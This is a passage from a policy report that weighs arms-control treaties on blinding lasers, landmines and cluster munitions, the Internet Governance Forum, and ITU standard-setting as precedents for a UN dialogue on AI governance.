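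Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, and the idea was dropped. A few of the states most closely concerned agreed on the text of the hardest article among themselves and presented it as the only possible wording. Fifteen governments said they would have preferred a stricter protocol, but they accepted this one.

The Pentagon ordered the army to stop its rifle-mounted laser on 5 October 1995, while negotiators were still in Vienna. It said it hoped to prevent the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon" and wanted to take a lead in the talks. Doswald-Beck found signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser too. The protocol entered into force in July 1998, and an undated copy of the United Nations treaty list shows 109 parties.

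This is strong evidence that a UN negotiation changed conduct, the last of the five kinds of influence set out earlier. An army gave up a weapon it was about to buy and named the talks as part of its reason. But it gave up little, because soldiers who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead, and the protocol still allowed every laser that made other weapons more accurate. The banned weapons were also small and likely to spread, so American soldiers could have expected to be among the victims. Both governments probably had little to gain from cheating, which would explain how the protocol could work without inspectors.

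### Ottawa and Oslo

Antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, were a much harder case. Many armies had large stocks and relied on them to protect borders and positions. The Vienna conference broke down over mines and resumed in Geneva, where it agreed in May 1996 on restrictions instead of a ban. Armies could keep using the mines if they were detectable and either lay in marked and guarded areas or destroyed themselves after a set time. States could delay some of these requirements for nine years.

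In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when the other governments refused. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa less than three months later, and 122 states signed.

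Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on impact and can kill people years later. In November 2006, after the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, Norway announced separate talks. States adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and began signing it in Oslo that December.

The CCW's parties kept negotiating a weaker protocol on cluster munitions, with American support, until about 50 states rejected it in 2011. Most of these states had already signed the full ban and did not want a second treaty that made some of the weapons legitimate again. The consensus rule allowed them to block the protocol, which in this case protected the stronger standard.

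| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | December 1997 | December 2008 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania (December 2025), Finland (January 2026), Poland (February 2026) | Lithuania (March 2025) |
| Military powers outside | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States | The same seven, and Turkey and Ukraine among others |

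Members of the cluster munition treaty have largely complied with it. Mines Action Canada (2026), a campaign group that supports both treaties, reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after it joined. Members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. According to UN News (2025), 18 countries have stopped making the weapons, and all except Argentina are members. Some of these states may have joined because they no longer wanted the weapons, but many gave up usable stocks.

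Another 18 countries still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, and none of them has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) lists them, including China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and reports signs of new production in nine. Both lists include Poland and Romania, which are members of the European Union.

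### The withdrawals

The five states that left the landmine treaty cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, says no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many exits and adds that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. The treaty allows a state to leave on six months' notice unless it is at war. Ukraine, which is at war, instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

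The treaty had 166 members before five states withdrew and Lebanon joined. It now has 162, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The total matters less than which states left. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, so they had the most reason of any members to expect a land invasion, and they kept the ban only until they felt they needed the weapon. Membership also barred them from using mines, while Russia had never accepted the ban and was using mines on a large scale. But a border with Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals, since Norway has one too and stayed in.

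### Evidence on states that never joined

Supporters of the two treaties argue that bans stigmatize weapons, so even non-members hesitate to use them. Their best example is the United States. According to Abramson, it used banned landmines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and did not make new ones. It gave none away until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and it paid more for mine clearance than any other country. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009 and says it has long benefited from the stigma.

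The treaties probably explain only part of the American restraint. Congress had halted exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, so the same public concern may have produced both the treaty and the restraint. American forces also spent most of these years fighting insurgents, and had precision weapons for many of the targets they would once have hit with cluster bombs. For cluster munitions, the timing is some evidence that the treaty had an effect. In 2008, the year of the treaty, the United States announced that it would stop using its less reliable types by 2019. But in 2017 it postponed the ban indefinitely, as Human Rights Watch recounts.

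A better test came when the weapons seemed useful again. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on the use of landmines, and the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty. Only Russia also voted against it, while 25 non-members of the treaty voted in favour. Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions by 2020, has resumed production under a three-year American contract. Handicap International reports that in August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a member of the treaty.

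The United States may still be somewhat cautious about using antipersonnel mines. Mines found in Iran in March 2026 were of an American anti-vehicle type, which the treaty does not cover, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported no sign of antipersonnel mines in the images. A few images are weak evidence, though, and anti-vehicle mines may have suited the purpose better.

Russia shows less sign of restraint. It has used both landmines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used cluster munitions too. Of the 1,063 people known to have been killed or injured by cluster munitions worldwide in 2025, 927 were in Ukraine. The treaties seem to have made non-members more reluctant to use a weapon when they had little need of it and cared about their reputation, but governments that believed it would help them in a major war used it anyway, despite the stigma.

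### Why the three bans came about

The states that led each effort had to persist, and sometimes to take a risk. Sweden raised the issue of blinding lasers for nine years before states adopted the protocol banning them. Canada set a date for signing a landmine treaty before anyone had negotiated it. No government has yet done the same for autonomous weapons.

The weapons were also easy to define, which helped. A mine counts as antipersonnel if it is designed to be set off by a person's presence or contact, and the cluster munition treaty uses physical features such as the number and weight of the bomblets. Clearance workers can often identify either weapon from what is left on the ground, which lets campaign groups publish yearly reports on who has used it. The laser protocol has a much looser definition, based on what the designer intended, but the protocol still seems to have worked. A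 loose definition probably does less harm when states have little reason to exploit it.

Military value explains more of the pattern than definitions do. States that were about to deploy blinding lasers gave them up, but those that relied most on mines or cluster munitions stayed out of the treaties banning them. A weapon's military value can also change after a treaty enters into force, as it did for Finland and Poland.

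### A technology concentrated in two countries

Landmines and cluster munitions were simple enough for dozens of countries to make and use, so a treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still remove much of the danger, because its members had weapons to destroy and minefields to clear. A ban on the most capable AI systems could not do the same without the United States and China, because those systems come mainly from developers there. For illustration, suppose the two countries account for 90% of the development a ban is meant to stop. Even if every other country joined and complied fully, that 90% would continue, and more would continue if developers moved to the United States or China.

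The other members would have to rely on stigma or economic pressure. The American record on mines suggests that stigma works best when a country gives up little by complying, but both governments regard advanced AI as essential to their economies and armed forces. Economic pressure is more promising than it was for landmines, because AI developers depend on foreign suppliers, whereas the United States could make its own mines. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea provide chip-making machines or memory chips that are hard to replace, and they could make supply conditional on safety rules. They would have to accept large losses and probably American retaliation, and members of the Ottawa and Oslo treaties did not have to accept anything like that.

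The laser protocol may be the closer precedent for AI. The two portable weapons known to be near sale in 1995 were American and Chinese, though other countries had reportedly done research. Once the United States had changed its policy and China had agreed to negotiate, the conference finished the text in less than three weeks. Agreement can be easier when two countries lead a technology, because only their governments need to be convinced. But the United States and China gave up a weapon that neither army depended on, and they kept the rest of their laser technology. A limit on dangerous AI would be comparable only if it were similarly narrow, or if both governments saw the systems it covered as a danger to themselves.

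## The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the UN has convened every year since 2006, is the closest precedent for the Dialogue. It is a multistakeholder meeting, open to companies, civil society and technical experts as well as governments. Unlike the weapons talks, which governments held to write rules, it has no power to write any. The forum had plenty to influence, because internet use spread from about 15% of the world's population to 74% during its two decades.

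### The dispute over the root zone

Computers find a website by translating its name, such as example.org, into a numerical address. The directory they use, the domain name system, starts with a small file called the root zone, which lists the operator of every ending, such as .com or .br. In principle, whoever controls that file could remove a country's ending, and addresses under that ending would stop working for most of the world.

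In the early 2000s the United States held that power. A private non-profit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed the root zone under contract to the US government, which had to authorise every change. Brazil, China, South Africa and some Arab states objected, as *Impact of Internet Governance* (2013) recounts.

They pressed the point at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Several governments wanted a UN body to take over, and the obvious candidate was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and radio. The Geneva meeting could not resolve the issue, by the ITU's own account, so governments left it for Tunis. Between the two meetings, an expert group set out four options for oversight and separately recommended a discussion forum. According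 to BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide*, the final agreement kept the forum separate from the question of oversight. This let governments agree on the forum without agreeing on oversight.

The deal came late. The WSIS record lists seven meetings of the subcommittee on internet governance between 13 and 15 November 2005, and the summit opened on the 16th. The American delegation refused to consider giving up control of the root zone, and the compromise, known as the Tunis Agenda, left that control in place. Critics got a statement that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, and a promise of "enhanced cooperation" among governments on public policy. That promise produced little, and the second of two UN working groups on the subject ended in 2018 without agreeing on recommendations.

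Both sides also got the IGF. Under paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, the forum has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions, makes no binding decisions and has no part in the technical running of the internet. The United States could therefore accept it while giving up almost nothing, because the forum had no power over the disputed file.

### The two mandates compared

Paragraph 72 gives the IGF twelve functions. Most have some counterpart in the UN General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue.

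| IGF, paragraph 72 | Dialogue, resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| (a) Discuss public policy on key elements of internet governance | Discuss international cooperation on AI governance |
| (b) Connect bodies whose work overlaps, and discuss issues that no body covers | Discuss how different governance approaches can work together |
| (c) Work with intergovernmental organisations | UN agencies should consider its contributions when they help countries build AI capacity |
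| (d) Exchange information and best practice | Share best practices and lessons learned |
| (e) Advise on making the internet available and affordable in developing countries | Discuss access to AI applications in developing countries |
| (f) Strengthen stakeholders' part in other internet bodies | No equivalent |
| (g) Identify emerging issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations | No recommendations, but the Panel presents its report, and governments seek "common understandings" in 2027 |
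| (h) Contribute to capacity building | Inform capacity building |
| (i) Promote and assess the use of the summit's principles in internet governance | No equivalent |
| (j) Discuss critical internet resources, including the root zone | No direct equivalent |
| (k) Help find solutions to misuse that concerns everyday users | Discuss safe, secure and trustworthy systems |
| (l) Publish its proceedings | The co-chairs write a summary |

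The IGF and the Dialogue differ most on clause (g), which allows the IGF to make recommendations, although it has no procedure for agreeing on one. Malcolm (2008), in *Appraising the Success of the Internet Governance Forum*, considered the IGF unequipped for that part of its mandate and proposed small, moderated groups that would deliberate in person and online. The Dialogue has no general permission to make recommendations, but the 2027 consultations make it more likely than the IGF both to produce a text that governments regard as their own and to deadlock over one.

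Clause (j) lets the IGF discuss the resource that caused the dispute. None of the Dialogue's seven themes mentions the comparable resource in AI, the advanced chips and data centres that a few companies and countries control. The resolution mentions high-performance computing only as something developing countries lack. Delegates can still raise the subject, but the co-chairs are not required to give it time.

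### How the forum works

The UN Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which had 40 members in 2025, to plan the yearly meeting. The group chooses from themes and session proposals that anyone may submit. This process is more open than the Dialogue's, which leaves the choice to two co-chairs, and it produces a far more crowded programme. The 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had 262 sessions over five days, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). Many were workshops, which are panel discussions that participants organise themselves. Organisers submit their main points within hours, and the secretariat condenses these into "messages". As with the Dialogue's summary, governments don't negotiate the wording.

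Much of the forum's work takes place between meetings, and the Dialogue's mandate makes no provision for work of this kind. Thirty-two dynamic coalitions, which anyone can join, each follow a topic such as community-run networks. The forum also supports year-long projects, including one on AI, but in 2025 the secretariat had resources for only four, and demand was higher. More than 175 countries, regions and youth groups hold their own forums on the same open model. The first, in the Caribbean, began in 2005, before the global forum had met.

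The IGF's money comes from donations. The host government pays most of the cost of each yearly meeting, and a trust fund at the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs pays for the secretariat. Donors learned from a 2018 UN presentation, quoted in BTW Media's *The IGF Funding Ledger and the Shape of the Programme*, that the regular UN budget could not cover a shortfall. The fund received just under $20 million between 2006 and 2025, according to the IGF's *Status of Donors' Contributions*. Finland gave the most, about $2.7 million, followed by the European Commission. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together gave about $650,000, roughly half as much as the Netherlands.

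Donations to the forum have been erratic. They fell from $949,000 in 2010 to $191,000 in 2011, then rose to $1.2 million in 2012. The United States made a "one-time" gift of $350,000 in 2013, when IP-Watch's *US State Dept Donates US$350K to UN-Led Internet Governance Forum* (2013) called the forum "perennially cash-strapped". The United States gave the same amount in 2014 and has given nothing since.

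By 2025 the forum's finances had improved. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) records $2.5 million in income and $1.9 million in spending, including $1.2 million on staff. National and regional forums raise their own money, some of it from the same donors. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, gave nearly $300,000 in 2019 to the global forum, ten regional events and 29 national forums and training schools, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Supporting Internet Governance Forums* (2020).

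### Who attends

About 9,400 people took part in 2025, about 3,400 of them in person. Over 40 ministers, deputy ministers and digital ambassadors joined the high-level sessions, and close to 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff came from more than 30 countries. The 2016 meeting in Mexico drew about 2,000 people on site and another 3,000 online, according to *Internet Governance and IGF16* (Kleinwächter, 2016).

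The mix of participants has varied a good deal, as the secretariat's figures show.

| Meeting | Governments | Companies | Civil society | Technical community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2021 | 19% | 25% | 35% | 12% |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 29% | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Japan, 2023 | 16% | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 48% | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| Norway, 2025 | 35% | 14% | 34% | 10% |

I would not read a trend into these numbers. They probably depend mostly on where the forum is held, since many people attend because it is nearby. In 2025, 36% of participants were there for the first time, mostly from Norway and its region, and 63% of all participants came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes North America. The figures also don't show how senior the company representatives were. Large technology companies are involved in the forum. Vint Cerf, who co-designed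 the internet's basic protocols and spent many years at Google, has chaired its Leadership Panel, a 15-member group that advises on strategy. But the companies' small donations suggest that the forum has never been a high priority for them.

### Evidence of effects

The forum's effects are hard to measure partly because people disagree about its purpose. An early assessment, *Internet Governance Forum*, found that some participants saw the forum as an autonomous body for managing the internet, others as only a by-product of the Tunis compromise over ICANN, and others as an experiment in diplomacy.

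In 2012, after the forum had run for six years, a working group of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development recommended that it produce more tangible results that others could use and improve its visibility, working methods, funding, participation, and links with other bodies. Some participants were more satisfied. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that works on internet access and rights, told the group in its answer to the commission's *Questionnaire on improvements to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* that the forum had "mostly done well" in keeping to the Tunis provisions on its structure. The secretariat was still reporting in 2025 on how it was carrying out the working group's recommendations.

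The most detailed evaluation is *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), which was written for the British government and based on 48 interviews and more than 1,500 documents. It separates direct effects, which it attributes mainly to the forum, from indirect ones, where the forum was one influence among several. All the interviewees had long experience of the forum, and 93% strongly supported its renewal. People who found the meetings useless had presumably stopped going, so the interviews are better evidence of how the forum might have an effect than of how large the effect was.

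The evaluation's main example is the growth of internet exchange points in Africa. At an exchange point, local networks pass traffic directly to one another. Without one, an email between customers of different providers in the same city may travel to Europe and back, and the providers pay to carry it. Africa had 19 exchange points in 2010, 46 in 2020 and 53 in 2023.

Caeiro and colleagues trace the forum's contribution in three steps. From 2007, sessions at the global forum explained why exchange points mattered and put African engineers in touch with experts. From 2012, regional forums turned to funding, and one organiser used the process to win a grant. National forums then brought competing operators together with regulators to sort out practical questions, such as whether an exchange point needed a licence.

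That account is plausible, but it doesn't show how many exchange points Africa would have had without the forum. African internet traffic was growing in any case, and Luxembourg and a European Union trust fund gave money to a separate programme to build exchange points. Caeiro and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold increase, which slightly overstates the rise from about 12 in 2007 to 53. I think the evidence supports the weaker claim that the forum helped some countries build exchange points sooner.

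A smaller but clearer example comes from Brazil. Community networks are local networks that residents own and run, often where commercial providers see no profit. When Brazil's telecommunications regulator recognised them in 2020, it cited a manual by the IGF's dynamic coalition on community networks. This citation is better evidence than a participant's memory, though it does not prove that Brazil would have decided otherwise without the manual. The evaluation also lists Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico among the countries that introduced licences for such networks. Mexico is a weaker case because it created non-profit licences in a 2014 law, before the coalition existed.

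Both examples mainly involve coordination problems. Most networks in a city benefit from exchanging traffic once enough others do. They had lacked information, trust and a neutral party to convene them, which a forum without powers can supply. Neither example required a powerful government or company to give up something it wanted to keep.

### Decisions taken elsewhere

The United States eventually gave up its control of the root zone, but not through the IGF. In March 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had damaged trust in its role, the US government announced that it would give up this control on the condition that no government or intergovernmental body take its place. People from companies, technical bodies, civil society and governments worked out the new arrangements, mainly through ICANN, and the US government's contract with ICANN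 expired on 1 October 2016.

Caeiro and colleagues argue that years of discussion at the IGF had softened entrenched views and given the transfer legitimacy, which they class as an indirect effect. Their claim is hard to test but reasonable, since many of the same people took part in both the forum and the transfer. If they are right, this was the forum's most important result. The transfer still fell well short of what the critics had asked for in Tunis, because oversight went to ICANN's own participants and the UN got no control.

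The strictest rules for large internet companies have come from legislatures. The European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under two 2022 laws, the limit is 6% for the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and the risks that platforms create, and 10% for the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. IGF participants had debated many of the same problems for years, and Caeiro and colleagues credit those debates with some influence on laws against online harms. But companies face no penalty for ignoring an IGF message, while breaking one of these EU laws could bring fines in the billions.

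### Talking shop or neutral ground

Critics often call the forum a talking shop. *Under the UN's Shadow*, from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that the IGF's impact has been "hardly noticeable" because it cannot turn recommendations into concrete results, and that this encouraged others to set up rival forums. A friendlier critic, writing for APC, complains that too few views are represented, though he does not object to talk itself. Speakers at the IGF, he writes, tend to assume that nobody present will disagree with them, and people with markedly different views tend to stay away.

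Defenders reply that the forum was useful because it lacked power. BTW Media's *Why the IGF Was Useful Because It Was Powerless* makes this case, and Caeiro and colleagues count frank conversation, free of negotiated outcomes, among the forum's strengths. An American official could discuss the root zone without risking a vote on it, and a Chinese official could hear criticism of censorship without having to block a resolution. Both countries were still among the largest sources of on-site participants in 2025. By contrast, when governments tried to write binding telecommunications rules at a 2012 treaty conference, they split into two camps.

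The reply is partly right. The forum did keep rival governments coming, which a body with powers might not have done. But they could attend with little effort, and governments that wanted more state control pursued it mainly at the ITU and in their own laws. Regular contact also did not reconcile their basic positions. When the Assembly reviewed the summit's results in 2025, states still disagreed about governance models and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

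The United States opposed the new AI bodies, as its vote against the Panel's membership showed, even though the Dialogue can bind it no more than the IGF can. The reason may be that the IGF protected an arrangement the United States valued. In 2005, the realistic alternative to the IGF was continued pressure to put the domain name system under the UN. American AI companies face no comparable threat, so the Dialogue offers Washington much less. In this respect, the IGF's record probably makes the Dialogue's prospects look better than they are.

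### A permanent forum

The IGF began with a five-year mandate, which the General Assembly renewed for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. On 17 December 2025 the Assembly made the forum permanent in paragraph 99 of its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). States adopted the document by consensus, although several delegations had reservations. The Internet Society called the outcome "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*.

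The forum gained security but no new authority. The Assembly asked it to report its results to other UN bodies, which should take them into account, and to develop a dialogue among governments that other participants can join. That would make the IGF's design a little more like that of the Dialogue, which has a separate segment for governments. The Dialogue's trial period is much shorter than the IGF's was, and its future could be decided after only two meetings.

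It is less clear who will pay for a permanent IGF. The Assembly promised "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable source of funding. Cerf had argued at the 2025 meeting that regular UN funding would give the forum stability, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #222 IGF Support Association* (2025). But less than two weeks after the decision, governments finished negotiating a 2026 UN budget that largely followed a proposal to cut resources by 15% and posts by almost 19%, as IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports.

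The forum has continued to receive large gifts. Germany had given almost $1.2 million by early February 2026, more than half of what all donors gave in 2025. In June, ICANN approved a one-time contribution of $1 million (Atohoun, 2026, *ICANN Announces US$ 1 Million Contribution to Support the Internet Governance Forum*). ICANN, which was at the centre of the original dispute, is now one of the forum's main funders.

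The next meeting is due to open in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. The IGF (2026) schedule, published on 5 December, lists 359 sessions over five days. The meeting's theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence" (APC, 2026). The older forum is therefore taking up the Dialogue's subject, with more time and more sessions than the Dialogue has, and with a permanent mandate.

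## Technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union

Some governments had wanted to put the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in charge of the root zone. Twenty European states founded the ITU in Paris in 1865 to link their telegraph lines, and it became a UN agency after the Second World War. It has 194 member states. Unlike the IGF, it writes technical rules that engineers build into equipment. Some of those rules govern every radio transmitter on earth, while others have had almost no users.

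### Voluntary standards and binding regulations

The ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary. Every four years a conference of member states divides the work among study groups, of which there are now ten. Governments, companies and universities that belong to the ITU send the groups written proposals, known as contributions. An editor, who often works for one of the companies, turns the proposals that remain after discussion into a draft.

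Most draft standards take a fast route to approval. Once a study group considers a technical draft ready, the ITU posts it for four weeks of comments. If nobody raises a serious objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation, usually without a vote by any government. Drafts that affect policy or regulation take a slower route. The secretariat first consults all member states, and a single state can then block approval. A Recommendation becomes compulsory only if a country writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract.

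The Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds every member state. They divide the radio spectrum into bands and specify which services, such as broadcasting, aviation or mobile phones, may use each band in each part of the world. Governments revise them at a world radio conference every three or four years. Companies lobby hard before these conferences and often sit in national delegations, but only member states make the decisions.

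### Why radio rules work

The ITU's clearest success is managing radio spectrum, which is mainly a coordination problem. If two stations on either side of a border use the same frequency, listeners in both countries hear noise. Each government may want the better frequency for itself, but both would rather accept an agreed split than have no usable signal. A station that later moved onto its neighbour's frequency would spoil its own reception too.

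Common rules also bring large gains. An airliner can call for help on 121.5 MHz almost anywhere in the world. Manufacturers can sell one phone model in many countries because governments have opened similar bands to mobile networks.

States still fight over spectrum and satellite orbits. The draft strategic plan that the United States edited in its *Proposed updates to the ITU Strategic Plan (Resolution 71 Annex 1)* (2025) calls both "limited natural resources". A state that registers a planned satellite network first generally has priority, and later operators must work around it. This favours countries that can afford to launch early, so in the 1980s developing countries won a plan that reserves some orbital positions for every state. In 2019 governments also set deployment deadlines for large satellite constellations, because operators had been registering networks they might never build.

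In the latest case, the ITU's member states adopted their first top-level resolution on radio spectrum for lunar exploration on 26 November 2026. China, Russia and Brazil had proposed it, according to the Chinese industry ministry's *中俄巴联合推动国际电信联盟月球探索新决议在2026年全权代表大会顺利通过* (MIIT, 2026). Ten countries have already registered satellite networks for lunar missions. ITU (2026) expects hundreds of missions in the coming decades, all of which will need clear radio links. The resolution supports studies and cooperation, but only a radio conference could make new binding rules on frequencies. Still, governments are starting on the problem before the Moon gets crowded, whereas they did not manage to act early on autonomous weapons.

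The system works much less well when a state wants to cause interference. In 2010 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board asked Iran to stop transmissions from its territory that were jamming foreign satellite broadcasts, but the jamming continued. In 2024 the board asked Russia to stop interference with European satellites. The regulations prohibit such interference, but the ITU cannot fine a state or switch off a transmitter. Compliance therefore depends on states' own interest in avoiding interference, which a government lacks when it wants to jam a foreign news channel.

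### OSI and X.400

Voluntary standards depend even more on whether people want to use them. In the late 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, began the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) project in 1977, and the ITU's standards arm joined. They planned a complete set of rules for computer networks, from electrical signals up to applications such as email. Telephone companies, computer manufacturers and European governments supported the project. From 1990, the United States required its federal agencies to buy compatible products.

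By then OSI already had a working competitor in the internet protocols, known as TCP/IP. Researchers with American military funding had moved their network to these protocols on 1 January 1983. The University of California at Berkeley soon distributed a version with its operating system, so universities could connect without waiting for OSI products. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an informal body that any engineer can join, took over the development of the protocols in 1986. It published its documents free and expected working software before it advanced a standard. OSI's committees had to reconcile the interests of rival manufacturers and telephone monopolies, often by including several options, and products came late and cost more.

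The ITU published its email standard, X.400, in 1984. It had features that early internet mail lacked, such as delivery confirmation. But an X.400 address listed a person's country, service provider, organisation and name in separate fields, because the designers assumed that licensed telephone companies would carry the messages. An internet address needed only a name, an @ sign and a domain. The United States dropped its OSI purchasing requirement in 1995. X.400 survives in air traffic control and some military networks, where a few organisations can agree to use it, but almost everybody else uses internet mail.

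### X.509 and H.264

The ITU had more success with X.509, a format for digital certificates that it published in 1988 as a by-product of the same effort. A certificate links a cryptographic key to a name and carries the signature of an organisation that vouches for the link. The format was part of X.500, a planned worldwide directory of people and organisations, which nobody built on that scale.

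In the mid-1990s, Netscape needed a way for browsers to check that they had reached the right website, so it adopted the X.509 certificate format without the directory. The ITU and ISO added extension fields to the format in 1996. In 1999, the IETF published its version, which specified how internet software should use those fields, for example to hold a domain name. Nearly every secure website now depends on an X.509 certificate.

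However, the ITU does not control how the web uses its format. Browser makers decide which organisations may issue certificates, and they set the detailed rules together with those organisations. In March 2026 they cut the maximum life of a new website certificate from 398 days to 200. An issuer that ignores such a rule risks browsers rejecting its certificates, which would soon put it out of business, while the ITU has no comparable sanction.

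The H.264 video standard came closer to being the ITU's own success. In 2001, the ITU's video experts formed a joint team with those of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards. Engineers from companies and research institutes tested competing techniques on the same video clips, and the team compared the picture quality each technique achieved with the amount of data it needed. The standard appeared in 2003 and needed roughly half as much data as its predecessor, MPEG-2, for similar quality. Television broadcasters, Blu-ray discs, phones and video websites all came to use it.

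| Standard | Who wanted it | Who shaped the version in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSI and X.400 | Governments, telephone companies, manufacturers | ITU and ISO committees | Lost to internet protocols, apart from niches |
| X.509 | Browser makers, later all secure websites | ITU and ISO, then the IETF | Nearly universal, under rules set elsewhere |
| H.264 | Makers of video equipment and services | Joint team of ITU, ISO and IEC | Dominant for well over a decade |

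OSI failed despite having more government support than X.509 or H.264, so that support does not explain which standards succeeded. X.509 and H.264 each solved a narrow problem for companies that were about to ship products, and those companies' engineers could adapt the standard or had helped to write it. Adopting OSI meant replacing a whole system when a free one that already worked was spreading.

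Luck and timing also mattered, and three cases are too few to show how much. But H.264's successor supports the same reading. When it appeared in 2013, its patent holders split into several groups that charged separate fees. Although the successor was technically strong, Google, Amazon, Netflix and others responded by developing a free alternative outside the ITU.

### The Dubai conference

Some governments wanted the ITU to have more say over the internet than it had gained through the market. In December 2012, ITU member states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone companies exchange and charge for international traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed to bring internet names and addresses under government control, but withdrew the proposal after it leaked. The final text still had articles on network security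 and spam, and a non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to play a larger role in internet policy. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use the new wording to justify censorship.

ITU leaders had promised to proceed by consensus, but on the last full evening Iran called for a vote on a disputed sentence about states' right of access to telecommunication services. Its side won by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States announced it would not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others followed. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did.

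The new treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that had accepted it, while the 1988 version still applied to their relations with the others. The new treaty made little visible difference to the internet. Most of the companies and engineers that ran the network were in countries that refused to sign, and the signatories could already censor traffic at home without a treaty. The majority therefore gained no new power over the system they wanted to change.

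The argument has continued. An ITU expert group kept reviewing the treaty, and in August 2025 the United States was still seeking changes to the group's conclusions in its *Proposed revisions to the draft final report* (2025). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that some states wanted to reopen negotiations and others wanted to end the review before the November 2026 plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years and is the ITU's highest authority. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) warned that resolutions could also extend the ITU's authority over internet standards and network design. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had resolved these disputes.

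### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, with Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry, asked the ITU to start work on a new network design called "New IP". Huawei argued that holograms, remote surgery and factory control would need guaranteed data delivery times, which the existing internet could not provide. It proposed that the ITU develop the new protocols from the top down.

The IETF replied that engineers were already working on guaranteed delivery within the existing protocols and that a separate system would make networks less compatible. Western governments and civil liberties groups also feared that a design with more control inside the network would make it easier for a government to identify users and cut them off. Huawei denied any such purpose. The proposal was so vague that this fear was hard to test, but China's record of censorship made it reasonable.

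The ITU never adopted New IP as a programme of work, though parts of the idea returned under other names. Formal approval would probably not have led to wide use, because network operators outside China had little reason to pay for new equipment when they could get the same results by upgrading what they had. As with OSI, the sponsors tried to start at the ITU with a design that few others had asked for.

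### Facial recognition

Companies have found it easier to advance ITU standards that attract less attention. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights lawyers complained that some drafts went beyond technical compatibility and described uses, such as monitoring people in public places. Few civil society organizations attend the ITU's study groups, which meet often, for days at a time, and mostly discuss engineering.

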